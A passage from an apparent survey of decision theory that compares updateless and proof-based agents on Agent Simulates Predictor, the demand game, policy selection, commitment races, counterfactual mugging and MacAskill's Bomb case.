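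The result does not depend on the length limit N, since it also holds in a version with no limits, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. This version replaces PA with a system called PA+Π₁, which adds to PA every true statement of the form "for every number n, φ(n) holds", where a finite computation can check φ(n) for any particular n. "PA is consistent" is such a statement, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. Deciding what PA+Π₁ proves takes a *second-level oracle*, which can answer questions about programs that consult a halting oracle.

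Similarly, for any statement φ built from statements of this form with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves "φ is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves φ". Soundness gives one direction as before. For the other, any true φ follows from some true statements of the required form and some true denials of such statements. The true statements are axioms of PA+Π₁. If a denial is true, some n fails the check, and exhibiting that n gives a proof in PA.

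An agent with a halting oracle for ZFC one-boxes against a predictor with a second-level oracle for PA+Π₁, and gets $1,000,000. When they exchange oracles, the predictor proves that the agent will two-box whatever the prediction is, and the agent gets $1,000.

### What the agent proves about one-boxing

When LaVictoire's agent simulates its predictor, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that A()=1 implies U()=0 but doesn't prove that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000. Both implications are true because the agent doesn't one-box, so A()=1 is false. The agent chooses badly because its dependence relation includes only the implication that PA proves.

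The agent can prove that one-boxing pays nothing by computing Ω() and finding that the box is empty, without first proving that it won't one-box. The chicken rule doesn't block this proof, because the rule applies only when PA refutes an action. Looking for the best payoffs first protects the agent from proofs that do refute an action, but it doesn't help here either.

PA also cannot prove that this predictor is accurate. It already proves Ω()=2, so if it proved that the prediction matched the choice, it would prove A()=2. It would then prove every implication that begins with A()=1, including one with a payoff of $1,001,000. The agent would act on that implication and one-box, making A()=2 false even though PA had proved it. The agent can therefore prove the value of Ω() but not that it matches the choice, whereas in Nesov's world2() it can prove that agent2() returns the same value as agent()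 but not which value. In effect, the agent here reasons about world_fixed(), where the prediction is written in as a number.

In the discussion of the formal cases, a commenter noted that the agent's system, PA, doesn't prove that the predictor's system, ZFC, is consistent, so one could argue that two-boxing is right. The agent can verify that the predictor has a ZFC proof of "A()=2", but PA can't rule out that ZFC is inconsistent, which would make the proof worthless. On this reading, the agent treats the prediction as unrelated to its choice because it has no good reason to think otherwise.

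That would explain some caution, but the agent is certain that one-boxing pays nothing. If it only doubted the predictor, it might have no proof of what one-boxing pays. The same commenter found this certainty worrying, and thought it would be less so if the agent proved both payoffs for one-boxing or neither.

Giving the agent the predictor's axioms doesn't help either. Suppose the agent searches all the proofs of ZFC while the predictor still stops at length N, so the agent can find any proof the predictor finds. If the predictor found a proof that the agent two-boxes, ZFC would also prove that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, so the agent would one-box. If it found a proof that the agent one-boxes, the agent would conclude that the box is full and take both. In either case ZFC would have proved a falsehood, so the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty by default. The agent works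 this out and two-boxes for $1,000. In this version the predictor no longer foresees the choice, but the agent accepts all the predictor's axioms and still gets an empty box, so distrust of the predictor is not the whole explanation.

### The demand game

Nobody profits from the agent's mistake in ASP, but a weaker player does in a related game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

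The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it is a very good predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and respond as well as it can. The agent proves that the human writes 9, so it compares its own options with that number fixed. Writing 0 pays nothing, writing 1 pays $1, and writing anything higher takes the total above 10 and pays nothing. It writes 1, and the human gets $9. Two equally powerful agents might have settled on $5 each. (The human does well not to write 10. The agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to write 0.)

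Soares and Fallenstein say the human has an "epistemic high ground" or first-mover advantage, although neither player sees the other's number before writing. The human has this advantage because the agent's choice depends on the human's number, but the agent doesn't think the human's number depends on its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better predictive power can harm an agent.

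A forum post on the game, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, presents it as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. A smaller version, in which the numbers run from 0 to 3 and must add up to 3 or less, makes the comparison easier to check. The players' serious options are then 1 and 2 (the human's payoff comes first):

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
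| Human writes 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs have the structure of a different game, Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. The agent gives way because it has already proved that the human won't.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes the opposite result in games like Chicken, where a UDT agent can bully opponents that update on what they observe, or commit itself not to respond to bullying. It can't do this in the demand game because it ignores only its observations, and it learns the human's number by calculation, so it responds to that number as an updateful agent would.

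Suppose the agent instead had a policy of accepting any number up to 5 and writing 10 in response to anything higher. A human who understood this policy would write 5, and each player would get $5. If the human wrote 9 anyway, the agent would get nothing. If p is the probability that the human writes 5 because of the policy, and the human otherwise writes 9, the agent gets an average of 5p dollars. An agent that always gives way gets $1, so the policy is better if p is above 0.2. The agent would have to get p from its dependence relation. If that relation is provable implication, p is zero once the agent has proved that the human writes 9.

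### What the other relations recommend

Under provable implication, the agent should two-box in ASP once it can prove what the prediction is. Under a logical graph, what the agent should do depends on which arrows the graph contains, and this is unusually hard to decide in ASP. The predictor reasons about the agent, which suggests an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction. But the agent runs the predictor and uses the result, which suggests an arrow in the other direction. A causal graph can't contain both, because interventions need an order in which to recompute the nodes.

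As in the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent one-boxes if the graph has only the arrow from the function to the prediction, and two-boxes if it has only the reverse arrow.

A third graph may fit Drescher's description better. The predictor knows the agent's decision theory in general terms, so this graph could include a node for that theory, with arrows to both the prediction and the agent's final output. An agent that sets only its final output two-boxes, because the prediction isn't downstream of it. An agent that sets the node for its decision theory can one-box, but it needs to know which theories lead to one-boxing and which of those the predictor would recognise.

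Functional decision theory's definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't determine which of these graphs is correct. The definition covers two processes that compute the same function, but this predictor proves something about the result of the agent's computation in far fewer steps, and may never carry out the computation itself.

The answer is clearer if the agent supposes that it is a different program, as long as the predictor had access to the program. Imagine a program that does everything the UDT agent does, including running the predictor, but always returns "one box" at the end. The predictor has a short proof that this program one-boxes, so it fills the box. If the agent evaluates one-boxing by supposing that it is this program, it expects $1,000,000. A different program might one-box only after a long calculation that the predictor can't summarise. The predictor would then find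 no proof and leave the box empty, so supposing only "I am the kind of agent that one-boxes" doesn't determine the payoff.

One participant in the early discussions asked why UDT doesn't one-box anyway, as it does when both boxes are transparent. Calculating the prediction seems no different from looking into the box. If the prediction counted as an observation, the agent would compare these policies:

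| If it finds one-boxing predicted | If it finds two-boxing predicted | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | 1,000,000 |
| two-box | two-box | 1,000 |
| one-box | two-box | 1,000,000 with probability x, otherwise 1,000 |
| two-box | one-box | 1,001,000 with probability y, otherwise 0 |

The problem doesn't specify x or y. Either prediction would be accurate if the agent's policy is to conform to it, and neither would be if the policy is to defy it. A commenter who drew up this comparison concluded that always one-boxing is the best policy unless y is above 1,000/1,001. But the table assumes that the prediction responds to the policy, and the proof-searching agent fails to prove that it does. Slepnev told the participant that the agent finds no proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to predict one-boxing, because it doesn't know in advance that it will need only a small part of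 its computing power.

An agent that uses conditional probability can choose differently at different stages of its thinking. Let a be the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, and b the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000a and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000b + 1,000, so the agent should one-box if a − b is above 0.001. An agent that hasn't yet run the predictor and thinks it 99% accurate has a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, so it one-boxes. Once it has run the predictor and found that the box is empty, a and b are both zero, so it two-boxes. This assumes the agent still thinks the predictor could be wrong, since otherwise one-boxing would have probability zero and a would be undefined.

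The agent's conditional probabilities may mislead it even before it runs the predictor. Suppose the predictor always fills the box if its axioms are inconsistent, and otherwise leaves it empty for a two-boxer. If the agent trusts itself to one-box unless something has gone badly wrong, it might take its own two-boxing as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. If c is the probability of inconsistency given two-boxing, two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000c, which is more than $1,000,000 if c is above 0.999. The agent can therefore two-box although it considers an inconsistency very unlikely overall, because it considers two-boxing by mistake even less likely.

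An agent that avoids this trap can do a surprising amount of calculation before its advice changes. Suppose it begins with a 50% chance of one-boxing and thinks the predictor 99% accurate. It then runs part of the predictor's program and finds evidence that is L times as likely if the box is empty as if it is full. If this evidence has no other connection with its choice, the probabilities become

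- a = 99 / (99 + L)
- b = 1 / (1 + 99L)

The agent still one-boxes until L reaches about 99,000. At that point it thinks the box is about 99.9% likely to be empty even if it one-boxes, and the remaining 0.1% chance that the box is full is worth just enough to offset the $1,000 it would give up. If it finishes the calculation, it becomes certain that the box is empty and takes both boxes.

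## Choosing a policy before reasoning further

An agent that ends up with an empty box in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) has worked out the prediction before deciding what to do. The main remedy is to decide first and compute afterwards. Suppose that, before it runs the predictor, the agent gives the prediction a 0.9 probability of matching its choice, whichever choice it makes:

- one-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
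- two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

Given these beliefs, the agent should one-box. But once it has run the predictor, two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. So the agent should choose one-boxing before it runs the predictor, and keep to that policy whatever it computes later. A predictor that can follow this early reasoning will then fill the box.

Both calculations use conditional probability as the dependence relation. The remedy keeps that relation but changes the beliefs the agent applies it to. An agent that follows the remedy is *logically updateless*, meaning that when it chooses, it ignores its observations and also certain results of its own computation.

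### UDT 2 and policy selection

Dai proposed a version of this remedy, UDT 2, in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Unlike in the earlier theory, the agent chooses among programs that it could rewrite itself into, and it counts the time it spends deciding as one of the consequences of its decision. This time can matter if, for example, a predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes that it will two-box unless it has finished by then. An agent that deliberates for longer gets an empty box, whatever it decides.

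In ASP, before running the predictor, a UDT 2 agent can rewrite itself into a program that always one-boxes. UDT 2 can also handle the two labelled copies that defeated UDT 1.0. Each copy rewrites itself into "return A if the label is 1, otherwise return B", as long as its mathematical intuition treats the two rewritings as correlated. UDT 2 therefore still depends on the mathematical intuition subroutine, which Dai had left unspecified.

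Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a more precise version, using a logical inductor to supply the beliefs. The agent runs the inductor to an early stage, f(n), and uses its prices at that stage to choose a policy. The policy is a program that reads the inductor's prices at a much later stage, n, and returns an action. The policy "take whichever action looks best at stage n" leads to two-boxing in ASP. Under the early prices, it ranks below the policy "one-box whatever the later prices are".

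The agent has to add new policies to its list slowly. If the list grew too fast, the early prices of many policies would be badly wrong, and the agent would tend to pick one that was overpriced. Slower growth gives traders time to detect this pattern and make money by correcting it.

In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor runs an inductor for longer than the agent takes to choose its policy, but for much less than the agent's total time. It can therefore predict the policy but can't repeat all the agent's later reasoning. If the predictor fills the box when it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the best policy is to one-box very slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns the million plus an average of nearly $50. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 times the probability p that it gives to one-boxing, the agent's expected payoff in dollars is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1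 − p), so the agent should always one-box.

The approach also applies when the agent's existence is at stake. Suppose a creator wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs the agent's program only if it will predictably do so. The agent dislikes planting but prefers it to never existing. If it first deduces that it exists, it no longer has a reason to plant. If it chooses its policy before making this deduction, it plants the flowers, because at that stage it believes its existence depends on the policy. An agent whose axioms already include the fact that it exists has no such earlier stage at which to choose.

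A reply in *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* gives a speculative sketch of how the remedy might work with proofs. After thinking for a short time, the agent could adopt the policy of one-boxing if it later finds a proof that the predictor expects two-boxing. This policy makes the predictor less likely to find a proof of two-boxing, because the agent would invalidate it. The main difficulty, according to the reply, is that an agent that thinks for longer makes better decisions, but one that stops sooner has more control over what others can predict about it.

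### How long to think first

The early beliefs in the worked example had to be good enough to connect the prediction with the agent's choice. One-boxing is better only if the agent gives the prediction more than a 50.05% chance of being correct. A very early inductor may put this chance at 50%, in which case the agent two-boxes. If the inductor runs for too long, it learns what is in the box, and the agent two-boxes again. The agent has to choose its policy at some point between these two, and nobody has found a principled way to pick that point.

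Demski acknowledges that this depends on the function f and calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". The theorems about logical inductors describe how their beliefs behave in the long run and guarantee almost nothing about early stages. In principle, an agent could protect itself by choosing the policy of thinking longer before committing to anything. But it would choose this policy only if its early beliefs correctly represented how bad they were, which they may not.

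Making f grow more slowly lets the agent ignore facts that are easier to compute, but it delays the stage at which the agent has sensible beliefs. One commenter suggested looking for problems like ASP at the very beginning and deciding then what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise such problems. Another suggestion was to have the agent decide in several stages, choosing at each stage how to use the next. This gives the agent more chances to avoid learning something harmful, but it has to make the first decision with even less information.

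Policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge either, according to a proof sketch that *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. In its early stage, the agent might at first believe that crossing is safe. But as long as f keeps growing, however slowly, the agent eventually finds the argument in that stage that crossing leads to an explosion, and from then on it crosses only when it explores. One commenter doubted that the sketch goes through, and Demski had not checked it in detail. If the sketch is right, no choice of f helps, because the problem comes from what the agent infers about crossing, not from learning a prediction too soon.

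### When both players commit early

Committing early works well against an opponent that responds to the commitment. In the smaller demand game described above, writing 1 is a safe $1, while writing 2 earns $2 only if the other player gives way. Let q be the agent's early probability that the opponent will give way to a commitment to write 2. The commitment has an expected payoff of $2q, so the agent should make it if q is above ½. The commitment may well succeed against a human who can foresee it. But if two agents both start with q = 0.6, each commits expecting to earn $1.20, and neither gets anything.

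Demski argued in 2019 that this is a general problem for updateless agents. Such an agent wants the option of moving first in every game, so that other players have to respond to its policy. When two of them meet, each has a reason to commit before it has learned much about the other. This leaves them less time to choose, even though choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single action. Copies of one agent can coordinate by returning to the early beliefs they share, but strangers have no reason to expect that their early beliefs were the same. An agent that refuses to learn about a stranger can't find out whether they were.

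Soto (2024) discusses these *commitment races* in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. A commenter doubted that deterministic programs could race, since each only discovers what it was always going to do. Soto answered that neither program knows in advance what it will do. Each may believe that committing early makes the other more likely to give way, for instance because the other is running a rough simulation of it. If each regarded the other's choice as independent of its own, there would be no race. So the belief that others' reasoning depends on its policy both lets an agent one-box in ASP and gives it a motive to race.

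### Models of the world with a slot for the agent

An agent that thinks for as long as it likes can't avoid this difficulty by using ordinary random exploration to test what would happen. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* explains that such exploration fails in ASP, as it does in the repeated Newcomb problem described earlier, because the predictor can't tell when the agent is exploring. The predictor could take account of exploration if an early stage of the inductor determined when to explore. But that information would then be available to the later stages, so they would again give one of the actions almost no probability.

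*Asymptotic decision theory* needs no exploration. Its agent has a finite list of *embedders*, which are models of the world with a slot for a decision-making program. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes how the agent uses them:

1. It puts itself into each embedder and discards any whose expected payoff differs from what it actually gets.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how well an agent could do by optimising for that model.
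3. It picks the embedder with the highest estimate and acts as that model recommends.

For ASP, the list might include these three embedders, of which the first is correct:

| Embedder | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction varies with the agent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Box always empty | 0 | 1,000 |
| Box always full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

Suppose first that the list has only the top two embedders. If the agent two-boxes, both are consistent with its payoff of $1,000. The agent then favours the first, under which one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it switches to one-boxing. It receives the $1,000,000, which rules out the second embedder, and it keeps one-boxing. The agent has in effect chosen between Nesov's world2() and world_fixed() by acting on the more optimistic model and checking the result.

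The third embedder, "box always full", makes both choices unstable. Once the agent one-boxes, this embedder also matches what the agent gets, and it predicts $1,001,000 for taking both boxes. If the agent two-boxes as a result, it finds the box empty, discards the third embedder and has reason to one-box again. *Asymptotic Decision Theory* says the theory gets ASP right if the agent learns to use the correct embedder, but optimism doesn't guarantee that it will.

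Another limit is that the agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Its list also has to be finite. With an infinite list, the agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because there would always be another embedder in which the next press starts an endless run of rewards. The original paper on the theory also contained a false theorem about how well its agents perform. The writeup illustrates the problem with a predictor that puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects this kind of agent to leave. One box is plain, and the other is shiny and worth $10 in itself. The agent takes each box about half the time and averages about $5, although a program that always took the plain box would average about $500. The writeup replaces the theorem with a conjecture about a narrower class of problems, which remained open.

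### Hiding the agent's own choice with noise

Early beliefs about a prediction are useful in ASP, but an agent may need later beliefs about other things. Suppose two-boxing also earns a bonus of $2,000,000 when a certain distant digit of pi is 7, and the agent can compute the digit only at the later stage. Its early beliefs assign this a probability of 0.1, so it values two-boxing at 101,000 + 200,000 = $301,000. An agent that uses early beliefs to choose a single action will therefore one-box, which it values at $900,000, even when a little more thought would have shown that the bonus was available.

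Policy selection can deal with this by choosing "two-box if the digit is 7". In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, Nisan (2018) instead tried to define logical counterfactuals so that they combine the agent's early ignorance of its action with its later knowledge of everything else. The agent adds random noise to what it has learned by the later stage until the result carries no information about which action it will take. It then evaluates each action using its early beliefs, conditional on the action and on this noisy summary. The technique resembles differential privacy, in which noise lets someone publish statistics without revealing facts about individuals.

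Nisan later marked the article as having major flaws. The theorem and the examples needed a different measure of how much information the summary preserves, and the result depended heavily on how someone chose the facts to include. The bonus example shows another difficulty. If the agent two-boxes exactly when the digit is 7, revealing the digit also reveals the action. Noise that completely hides the action therefore also hides the digit, which is the one fact the agent needed.

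In Nisan's replacement, the agent chooses the definition of counterfactuals with the highest expected payoff under its prior. It gets the highest possible payoff in the class of problems he set up. But it still refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and he expected it to refuse to cross Troll Bridge.

### Whether repetition solves the problem

Kosoy has argued that much of the difficulty disappears once the agent can learn from experience. In an exchange with Demski, Kosoy distinguished weak predictors that learn from the agent's past choices from those that analyse its source code and ignore its choices. The agent has enough computing power to model the first kind fully, so it learns that consistent one-boxing will get the box filled, and it one-boxes. Kosoy's agent learns to two-box against the second kind, but Kosoy wasn't convinced that this was a fair test, because someone could write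 a one-line program that always defects and add a comment claiming that it defects only because it predicts the agent will. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about.

Demski then asked what happens if the agent cares little about the future. Suppose a predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous choice, and the agent gives the next round γ times the weight of this one. One-boxing now costs $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 to the next round's box, so it is worthwhile if γ is above 0.001. An agent with a lower γ two-boxes in every round. Kosoy thought this was correct because that agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later. Demski accepted the point for predictors that learn only from past rounds.

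They continued to disagree about predictors that can be right without any past rounds. Suppose the agent and a weaker predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before they play ten rounds. In the last round, the agent has no future payoff to protect, so it two-boxes. The predictor can foresee that and leaves the box empty. The same reasoning applies to the ninth round, the eighth and so on. An agent that two-boxes throughout gets $10,000, whereas one that predictably one-boxes gets $10,000,000. Demski thinks a preference for the present can't explain the two-boxer's loss, because the two-boxer does worse even in the first round.

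Kosoy objected that an agent with far more computing power than the predictor can work out the prediction and do the opposite, so nothing guarantees that the prediction will be right. Kosoy added that the agent would need some way of learning that the predictor is reliable, perhaps by meeting many others like it, and would then again learn that one-boxing leads to a full box. Demski replied that an agent able to defy the prediction has no reason to do so, and proposed a different kind of learning. The agent could practise on smaller problems while it thinks, notice that making some decisions early often gives better results, and commit before the predictor has finished.

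Kosoy then described an agent that could learn something close to this. At the start of each round, a predictor simulates the agent, and succeeds unless the agent runs programs that need too much computation for the predictor to follow. The agent can learn that the predictor cooperates if the agent avoids those programs and cooperates. Since this is the best payoff it can expect against a predictor it can't exploit, the agent settles on cooperating. It learns to remain predictable without a rule for when to stop thinking. But it learns this over many rounds, so Kosoy's model doesn't settle what the agent should do if it meets such a predictor only once, with no comparable practice.

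### Paying for a digit of pi

If an agent should sometimes ignore what it has computed, it needs to know how much to ignore. *Logical counterfactual mugging* replaces Omega's coin with a mathematical fact, which in Soto's example is whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. Omega asks for $100 in one case, and in the other it pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 if asked. For an agent that can't yet compute the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = $450. Once the agent has learned the digit and knows it is in the case where Omega asks for money, paying is a certain loss of $100.

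Under policy selection, the agent pays, as long as the digit is too hard to compute at the early stage. But an agent that refuses to learn digits of pi, or to act on them, gives up the other benefits of knowing them. Soto regards this as a fundamental trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of being updateless. If the agent knew that a quiz-show host would ask for the digit, it could compute the digit, answer and then forget it. Usually, though, the agent can't foresee which problems it will face or which facts will matter.

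Soto argues that others could still exploit an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on the new information, the agent would be updateless. Soto therefore treats what to update on as a free parameter that no theory sets for all agents.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this description, but said it moves the problem to the past self, which has to decide, before it knows how useful a fact will be, whether later actions should depend on it. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may therefore clash. Soto wrote the post because people had suggested that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict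 by being updateless. Soto put the chance that most of these systems would converge on the same degree of updatelessness below 50%.

One commenter proposed an agent that updates on all computations and no observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it wouldn't join a race to commit in ignorance. It would refuse to pay in logical counterfactual mugging, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare and accepted the loss. Soto answered that the boundary between computing and observing isn't sharp. Hebbar had the same difficulty with a result on a calculator's display. Another problem is that other agents might commit before thinking and take advantage of one that doesn't.

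An agent that updates on all its computations also does badly in ASP, where it takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. Someone who adopts this rule has to accept that result or argue that real predictors of this kind are as rare as people who bet on digits of pi.

### Learning when to stop paying

Demski came to favour a compromise called *open-minded* updatelessness. The agent remains updateless, but it can revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reconsiders the principles behind that prior. Demski's defence begins with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega returns every week, citing the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 each week. If one payment is worthwhile by the agent's prior, so is every later one, so an ordinary UDT agent pays forever. Many people who would pay once have doubts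 by the hundredth week, and stronger doubts if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

The prior can cause odder behaviour than this. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal probability to living on Earth and to living in a world where lizards reward anyone who would refuse Omega. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses Omega on Earth, as it might because of the rival to Omega described earlier. It continues to refuse however clear it becomes that it lives on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world it is in, and a broad prior will contain many possibilities like this one.

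Demski therefore considers a requirement called *eventual learning*. At time t, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier time f(t), which increases without limit. The agent still pays when Omega first appears, because it hasn't yet updated on the coin toss. It eventually does update on the toss, and then it stops paying. This resembles policy selection, where the early stage also gradually catches up and the choice of f is also open.

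Another way to limit the payments is to treat the two outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. In Demski's example, Omega visits five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent chooses the number of payments, k, that maximises the product of its final wealth on the two outcomes:

| Payments | Wealth if Omega asks | Wealth if Omega pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
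| 1 | 400 | 10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses, though it would have paid all five times if it had considered only expected wealth. Demski calls the bargaining idea hand-waving so far, partly because in a single mugging the party that pays gets nothing in return and has no motive to bargain.

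A critic can object that an agent which departs from its prior will wish it had bound itself not to. Demski answered that this assumes the prior was good. Nobody has proved that UDT agents would generally choose to stay as they are, and an agent whose broad prior gives weight to lizards might reasonably want to change. Soto replied that the agent still can't know in advance which updates are safe, since another agent might punish it for the very revision it considers wise. Demski thought it could at least accept some of the offers and refuse others, and so get part of the benefit of each approach. Soto agreed that this was possible across many decisions, but pointed out that the agent must still choose one approach or the other in each decision.

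Wyeth (2025) goes further in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. UDT requires an agent to keep every commitment that an earlier self would have made, and some of its supporters include commitments from before the agent existed, when it could have known nothing about the universe. If the agent also has to keep its early beliefs about logic, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, and Wyeth would not build a robot that way. The criticism is weaker against policy selection, because the policy can use later knowledge and the early stage improves from one problem to the next. But within a single problem, the agent must keep a bad policy even after it discovers the mistake.

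Wyeth's alternative is *Son of EDT*, the policy or successor that an evidential agent would choose for itself using everything it knows at the time. This agent does well in the Newcomb-like problems it anticipates, which Wyeth thinks is arguably all one can reasonably ask. In ASP, it one-boxes if it foresees the problem and binds itself before it has computed the prediction. If it already knows the prediction when it first considers the problem, it takes both boxes.

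Wyeth admits that this doesn't remove the danger of early commitments. An agent that is free to modify itself might start doing so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, unless its designer can give it a suitably cautious prior. But it may have to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself at all, in which case its first commitments would rest on better beliefs. Wyeth calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle" and suspects that there may be no tidier general theory.

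## Whether the arguments for a dependence relation settle the case

A defender of a dependence relation can accept whatever it recommends in a particular case, so examples alone rarely end the dispute. Supporters also argue more generally from what agents earn, what an earlier self would approve of, what one can prove about an agent's performance, or why a choice is right.

### Ending up richer

The argument from payoffs has two premises:

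1. On fair problems, agents that use a certain relation earn more than agents that use its rivals.
2. The right relation is the one whose users earn the most on fair problems.

Yudkowsky argues against causal decision theory (CDT) on the grounds that people facing Newcomb's problem should care more about leaving with the money than about having a theory that sounds reasonable.

Critics reject the second premise. Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if someone richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. The philosopher James Joyce imagined Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is a millionaire. According to Joyce, Rachel can wish she were like Irene without approving of Irene's choice, because she is wishing for Irene's options. Yudkowsky answers that Irene has those options only because of how she chooses, and that anyone who one-boxes,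 for whatever reason, gets them too. By contrast, people with the gene for throat abscesses may wish for other genes, but deciding differently would not change the genes they have.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the disagreement to what each side varies when comparing outcomes. Researchers in a drug trial change the treatment and hold fixed whatever the treatment doesn't affect. Varying the act in Newcomb's problem leaves the prediction fixed, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more. Varying the agent's decision theory changes the prediction too, so agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn far more. Greene prefers to vary theories because, allowing for differences in ability, belief and luck, it would be odd if rationality kept agents from their goals.

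This version of the argument supports a causal relation that starts from the agent's decision theory. It doesn't support correlation as such, because an agent who follows a theory that recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer. The argument also depends on when the predictor acts. Greene holds that if the predictor acted before the agent existed, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality.

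In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), the two ways of comparing come apart even when everyone agrees on how the predictor works:

| What the comparison varies | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The program that the predictor reasons about | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| The final output, with the prediction fixed | 0 | 1,000 |

The first row compares the UDT agent with a one-line program that always takes one box. Both programs could exist, so the comparison needs no logical counterfactual. Only someone who uses it to advise the UDT agent has to assume a dependence relation, because the agent must then treat its choice as a choice between programs. A defender of provable implication can reply that the one-line program is a different agent, so its earnings don't show what the UDT agent would have got by one-boxing.

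*Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes the question of whether another agent would have done better from the question of whether a different action by the same agent would have led to a better outcome. The post describes the first as easier to analyse and the second as what people really seem to care about. For the second, it proposes that an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action.

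In ASP, PA proves that LaVictoire's agent would earn less by one-boxing than by two-boxing, and it refutes neither action. So two-boxing was the agent's best available choice, judged by provable implication, even though a one-line program earns $999,000 more. Whether ASP counts against provable implication depends on whether one judges the agent by its own dependence relation or by what other programs earn.

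### Which cases to count

Schwarz objects that even the comparison between agents can favor either one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on which agents are compared. In the transparent Newcomb problem, people who would one-box on seeing a full box have a much higher expected payoff than two-boxers. But among people who see a full box, two-boxers get $1,000 more. Among those who see an empty box, the two groups can do equally well. One-boxers are richer on average only because they see full boxes more often.

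Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count this advantage. An engineer who wanted an agent to earn as much as possible over its lifetime would care which problems the agent was likely to face. But that engineer could change what the agent wants. Suppose each player in the twin prisoner's dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own. With the payoffs used earlier, if the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. A CDT agent with these preferences cooperates because cooperating is worth more in both cases.

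The same method works in ASP. An engineer could build a CDT agent that would give up more than $1,000 to avoid taking the second box. The predictor could easily prove that this agent one-boxes, and would fill the other box. Higher earnings therefore don't show which dependence relation an agent should use, because changing its preferences can also produce them.

A commenter replied to Schwarz that the cases in which one-boxers do worse are logically impossible when the predictor is perfect, since a two-boxer would never see a full box. Schwarz answered that the predictors in these examples were fallible. Schwarz also thinks it is better to test a theory by how it performs across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, but admits to having no proof of this. By this test, the UDT agent does well in ASP because it faces an empty box and gets $1,000, the most that anyone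 facing an empty box can get.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's Bomb case illustrates this choice of test clearly. In a slightly revised version, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking it means burning to death. Taking the right box sets off a harmless device that covers the room in glitter that will take hours to clean up. A predictor that died long ago put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that the person would take the right box on seeing a bomb. It was wrong in only one in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases.

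Suppose the person would pay $100 to avoid the cleaning. A policy of taking the right box on seeing a bomb then has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. A policy of taking the left box has an expected loss of 10^−24 times the badness of burning to death, so it is better unless this death is worse than losing $10^26. An updateless agent that accepts these values takes the left box even though it can see the bomb.

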